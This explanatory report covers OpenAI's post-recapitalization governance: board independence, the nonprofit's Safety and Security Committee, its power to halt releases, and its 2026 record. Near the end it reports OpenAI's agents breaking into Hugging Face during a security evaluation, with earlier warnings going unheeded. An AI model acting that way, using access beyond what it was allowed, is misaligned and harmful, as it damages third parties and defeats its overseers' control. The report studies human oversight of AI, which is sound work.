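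Delaware gave the nonprofit a year from the recapitalization to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not serve on the company's board. In early September 2026 Kolter was still the only such director, and the two directors who had joined in July sat on both boards. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* counts the condition as met about six weeks before the deadline, though it calls this the bare minimum.

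There is a small doubt about whether Christiano's appointment satisfies California's agreement. The agreement refers to "at least one current" nonprofit director besides the chair, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the nonprofit. One could read this as a promise to move an existing director off the company's board, but Christiano was a newcomer, so his appointment did not reduce the number of people on both boards. Delaware's condition requires only two nonprofit-only directors, which OpenAI now has.

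Kolter and Christiano are still only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors. Removing a company director takes a majority of six, so they would need at least four votes from people who sit on the company's board with that director.

The agreements also require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily meets the condition on a narrow reading of "independent". Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment, including Vélez and Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the California agreement. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes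 in Cerebras. Such ties are a reason not to let the company's board alone decide who is independent, though they don't prove that Altman or D'Angelo put his own interests first.

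## Power over safety decisions: the Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit can stop an unsafe release without replacing the company's directors. Its board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to hold back a model.

### Who sits on the committee and whom it answers to

The committee had four members in November 2025, when Tyler Whitmer discussed the final terms in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview. Zico Kolter, the chair, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Adam D'Angelo co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity, and Nicole Seligman is a former Sony president. Altman had originally been a member but stepped down. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. The four members from 2025 were still nonprofit directors that month, so the committee probably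 has five members now.

D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board and would be a majority of the five. Only the chair has to stay off that board. All members must consider only the mission when acting for the committee, but D'Angelo has a business interest because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer.

The committee answers to the nonprofit's board, which set out the committee's powers in an unpublished resolution dated 15 September 2024. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the nonprofit must give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The agreement sets no minimum notice period and gives the state no veto. The notice requirement doesn't seem to cover changes of membership, so a board that disliked the committee's decisions could probably replace its members without telling the state first.

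### What the committee may order and what it can find out

The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.

The agreement also required a contract between the company and the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public has not seen it. The approval right must be consistent with practice before the recapitalization, a requirement that is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know what that practice was.

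Whitmer thought one could at least argue that the committee decides for itself what counts as a safety or security issue. That reading would give it very broad power, while a narrower one would leave many risky decisions to managers. Not For Private Gain (2026), for example, calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

It is also unclear how far the committee can intervene before a release, which matters because a model can do harm while the company is still testing it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, guessed that the committee could probably stop dangerous training too. The approval right may allow this, since the committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the agreement expressly mentions only halting releases.

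Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information that the directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about AI safety and security. But these rights won't help him learn of a problem that managers keep from the directors.

The committee can investigate further through a services contract, which requires the company to give the nonprofit staff, models and research for free when the nonprofit reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Whitmer said the committee could in theory use this contract to get employees and computing power from the company for its oversight. That would help with technical work, but the employees would be checking their own employer.

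### A disputed release, step by step

In the earlier example, safety staff want three more months to test a profitable model. Suppose managers want to release it now and the committee sides with the safety staff.

1. **Managers propose the release (documented).** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, gives an internal Safety Advisory Group the job of judging whether the model crosses a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.
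2. **The committee reviews the model (partly documented).** Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had asked for more data before its "final review" of models. How early managers must involve it, and what they must show it, is unknown.
3. **The committee objects (documented).** It can require the three months of testing as a condition of release, or halt the release outright. Whether this takes a majority vote is unknown.
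4. **The company has to wait (partly documented).** The agreement provides for the committee's approval right, but the procedure for settling a dispute is unknown because the contract is not public.
5. **The company's board resists (partly documented).** Its directors can't lawfully cite lost profit, but they could argue that the committee has misjudged the risk or exceeded its authority. If they released the model anyway, the nonprofit's board could replace them, and the nonprofit could presumably sue over the contract. Whether the nonprofit's board could instead overrule its own committee is unknown.
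6. **The state intervenes (documented).** California's attorney general could go to court to enforce the agreement. As Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025, the attorneys general could also act if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.
7. **Outsiders learn of the dispute (mostly unknown).** The agreement doesn't require OpenAI to report an objection to anyone. The attorney general's staff could ask about one at their regular meetings with OpenAI, if they knew to ask.

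The company would find it hard to defy the committee openly. More likely, the nonprofit's board would persuade the committee to give way. Most members of that board are also company directors, so the same people would be on both sides of the dispute, and the public might never hear of it.

Not For Private Gain had hoped the attorneys general would require the committee to document its reasons at the time of each important decision, but the agreement contains no such rule. Since November 2026 there has been another possible source of information. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. They may notice a risk that the committee should know about, but their task is to assess OpenAI's technology, and it isn't clear that they would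 learn of a dispute between the committee and managers.

### Whether the members will use their power

In May 2025 Whitmer called the promise of nonprofit control largely meaningless, but by November he considered the committee's power real. The company's certificate of incorporation, which is difficult to change, now gives the mission priority in safety and security decisions. The committee also has explicit authority to halt a release and a right to the company's help.

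He also thought the certificate would make it easier for shareholders to sue directors who neglected safety. At present, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company, or about $10 billion in shares at the October 2025 valuation, can bring such a case. If OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares would be enough, though a listing could threaten the nonprofit's control in other ways.

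Whitmer thought the committee's four members were a reasonable team, but they were volunteers with other jobs who might have to block a product worth billions against the wishes of the company and its investors. He said leaving the work to them without any staff would be "a big failure mode". Wiblin thought even dozens of staff would not be excessive.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

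Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is some evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But it's not public which models were involved, how long the delays lasted, or whether they came before or after the recapitalization. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays mattered little to them. Neither formal request is known to have tested what happens when the committee refuses a release the company badly wants.

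### What the nonprofit kept and what it lost

The nonprofit retained its power over releases and the Charter's promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project that is closer to AGI and help it instead. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the "key concessions" the state had obtained.

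The Charter's promise to assist a competitor would be hard to enforce. It isn't in the company's certificate, and OpenAI has not said how it would carry it out, including how it would decide whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to AGI. The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but none of its published powers would let it order the company to assist a competitor. The nonprofit's board could try to make the company do so by replacing its directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but OpenAI had given little indication of how it regarded the promise.

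The nonprofit no longer has exclusive control over any AGI OpenAI builds. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded them. Under the terms announced in October 2025, the company can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032, even if OpenAI reaches AGI before then.

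The committee's veto replaces only part of what the nonprofit gave up. For example, the company might build an AGI that passes every safety test and plan to sell it only to a few corporations that could use it to dominate their markets. The nonprofit could once have refused because the plan would not benefit all of humanity. Now the committee could object only if it treated the plan as a safety or security issue. The nonprofit also doesn't control what Microsoft does with its licence, and Whitmer found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure a good outcome under those conditions.

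Not For Private Gain called this a "poignant loss", though it accepted that nonprofit control of AGI would be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. Wiblin suggested that the seriousness of the loss depends on how AGI arrives. If it comes suddenly and gives its owner enormous power, it matters a great deal whether a charity can decide how to use it. If AI improves gradually and its benefits spread through ordinary sales, there may be no single moment when the nonprofit would have needed to step in. Whitmer agreed that both were possible, but thought sudden arrival was likely enough to make the change a serious loss.

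### The committee's record in 2026

OpenAI had some warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. In June, staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the break-in.

The June advice looks like the kind of decision the committee exists to oversee, but it concerned a test rather than a release. Not For Private Gain wrote in its September assessment that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

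More broadly, the assessment questioned whether the nonprofit had the staff and access to supervise the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, about five months after the recapitalization, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone was employed to support the committee. Not For Private Gain therefore rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement to give the nonprofit the resources it needs. It gave OpenAI the same rating on the directors' duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, because of the July incident and others. But it rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony.

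These ratings are weaker than findings of a breach. The services contract is secret, so the committee may have unannounced help. Whitmer also co-wrote the assessment, so it is more a follow-up to his own doubts than an independent check on them. Still, in November 2025, before anyone knew how OpenAI would act, he had named dedicated staff as a sign to look for, and ten months later there was no public evidence of such staff.

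The Preparedness Framework was also out of date. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, so it didn't mention the committee's place in the nonprofit or its power, secured by the attorneys general, to halt releases. An employee who followed the framework would not learn that the committee could still stop a model within the risk limits. OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework.

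Christiano's appointment in September was the closest thing to a response on expertise. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new nonprofit director who knew enough to oversee safety, and Christiano fits that description. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable, and that developers could slow down where necessary. Someone who holds those views in public seems more likely than most directors to object to a release. But his appointment adds only one board member, and the committee would still need staff.

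The committee says little in public. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report on the appointment, said that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. It also said the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before. If so, the committee presumably approved Astra.

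Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It's unclear whether the committee asked for this decision, approved it or only heard about it. Jain's explanation fits a decision by managers. If they made it, the decision is evidence that the company can hold back a model on its own, but not that the nonprofit can make it do so.

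The committee also depends on employees who are willing to report problems. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up and work with outside experts. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, the committee will find it harder to learn what managers have not told the board if employees have become more cautious.

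California's lawsuit over the July incident does not rely on the restructuring conditions. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the attorney general wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He can win his public nuisance and deception claims without showing that the committee failed to do its job. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem, and that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His reply, as Boone quoted it, did not mention the committee.

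OpenAI's first annual public report on its progress toward the mission could fill some of these gaps. The attorneys general require a report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain completed its assessment in September, and it is unclear whether it has since. The group wants the report to include the committee's budget and staff numbers, each time the committee delayed or halted a model, and what managers told the committee before the July incident.
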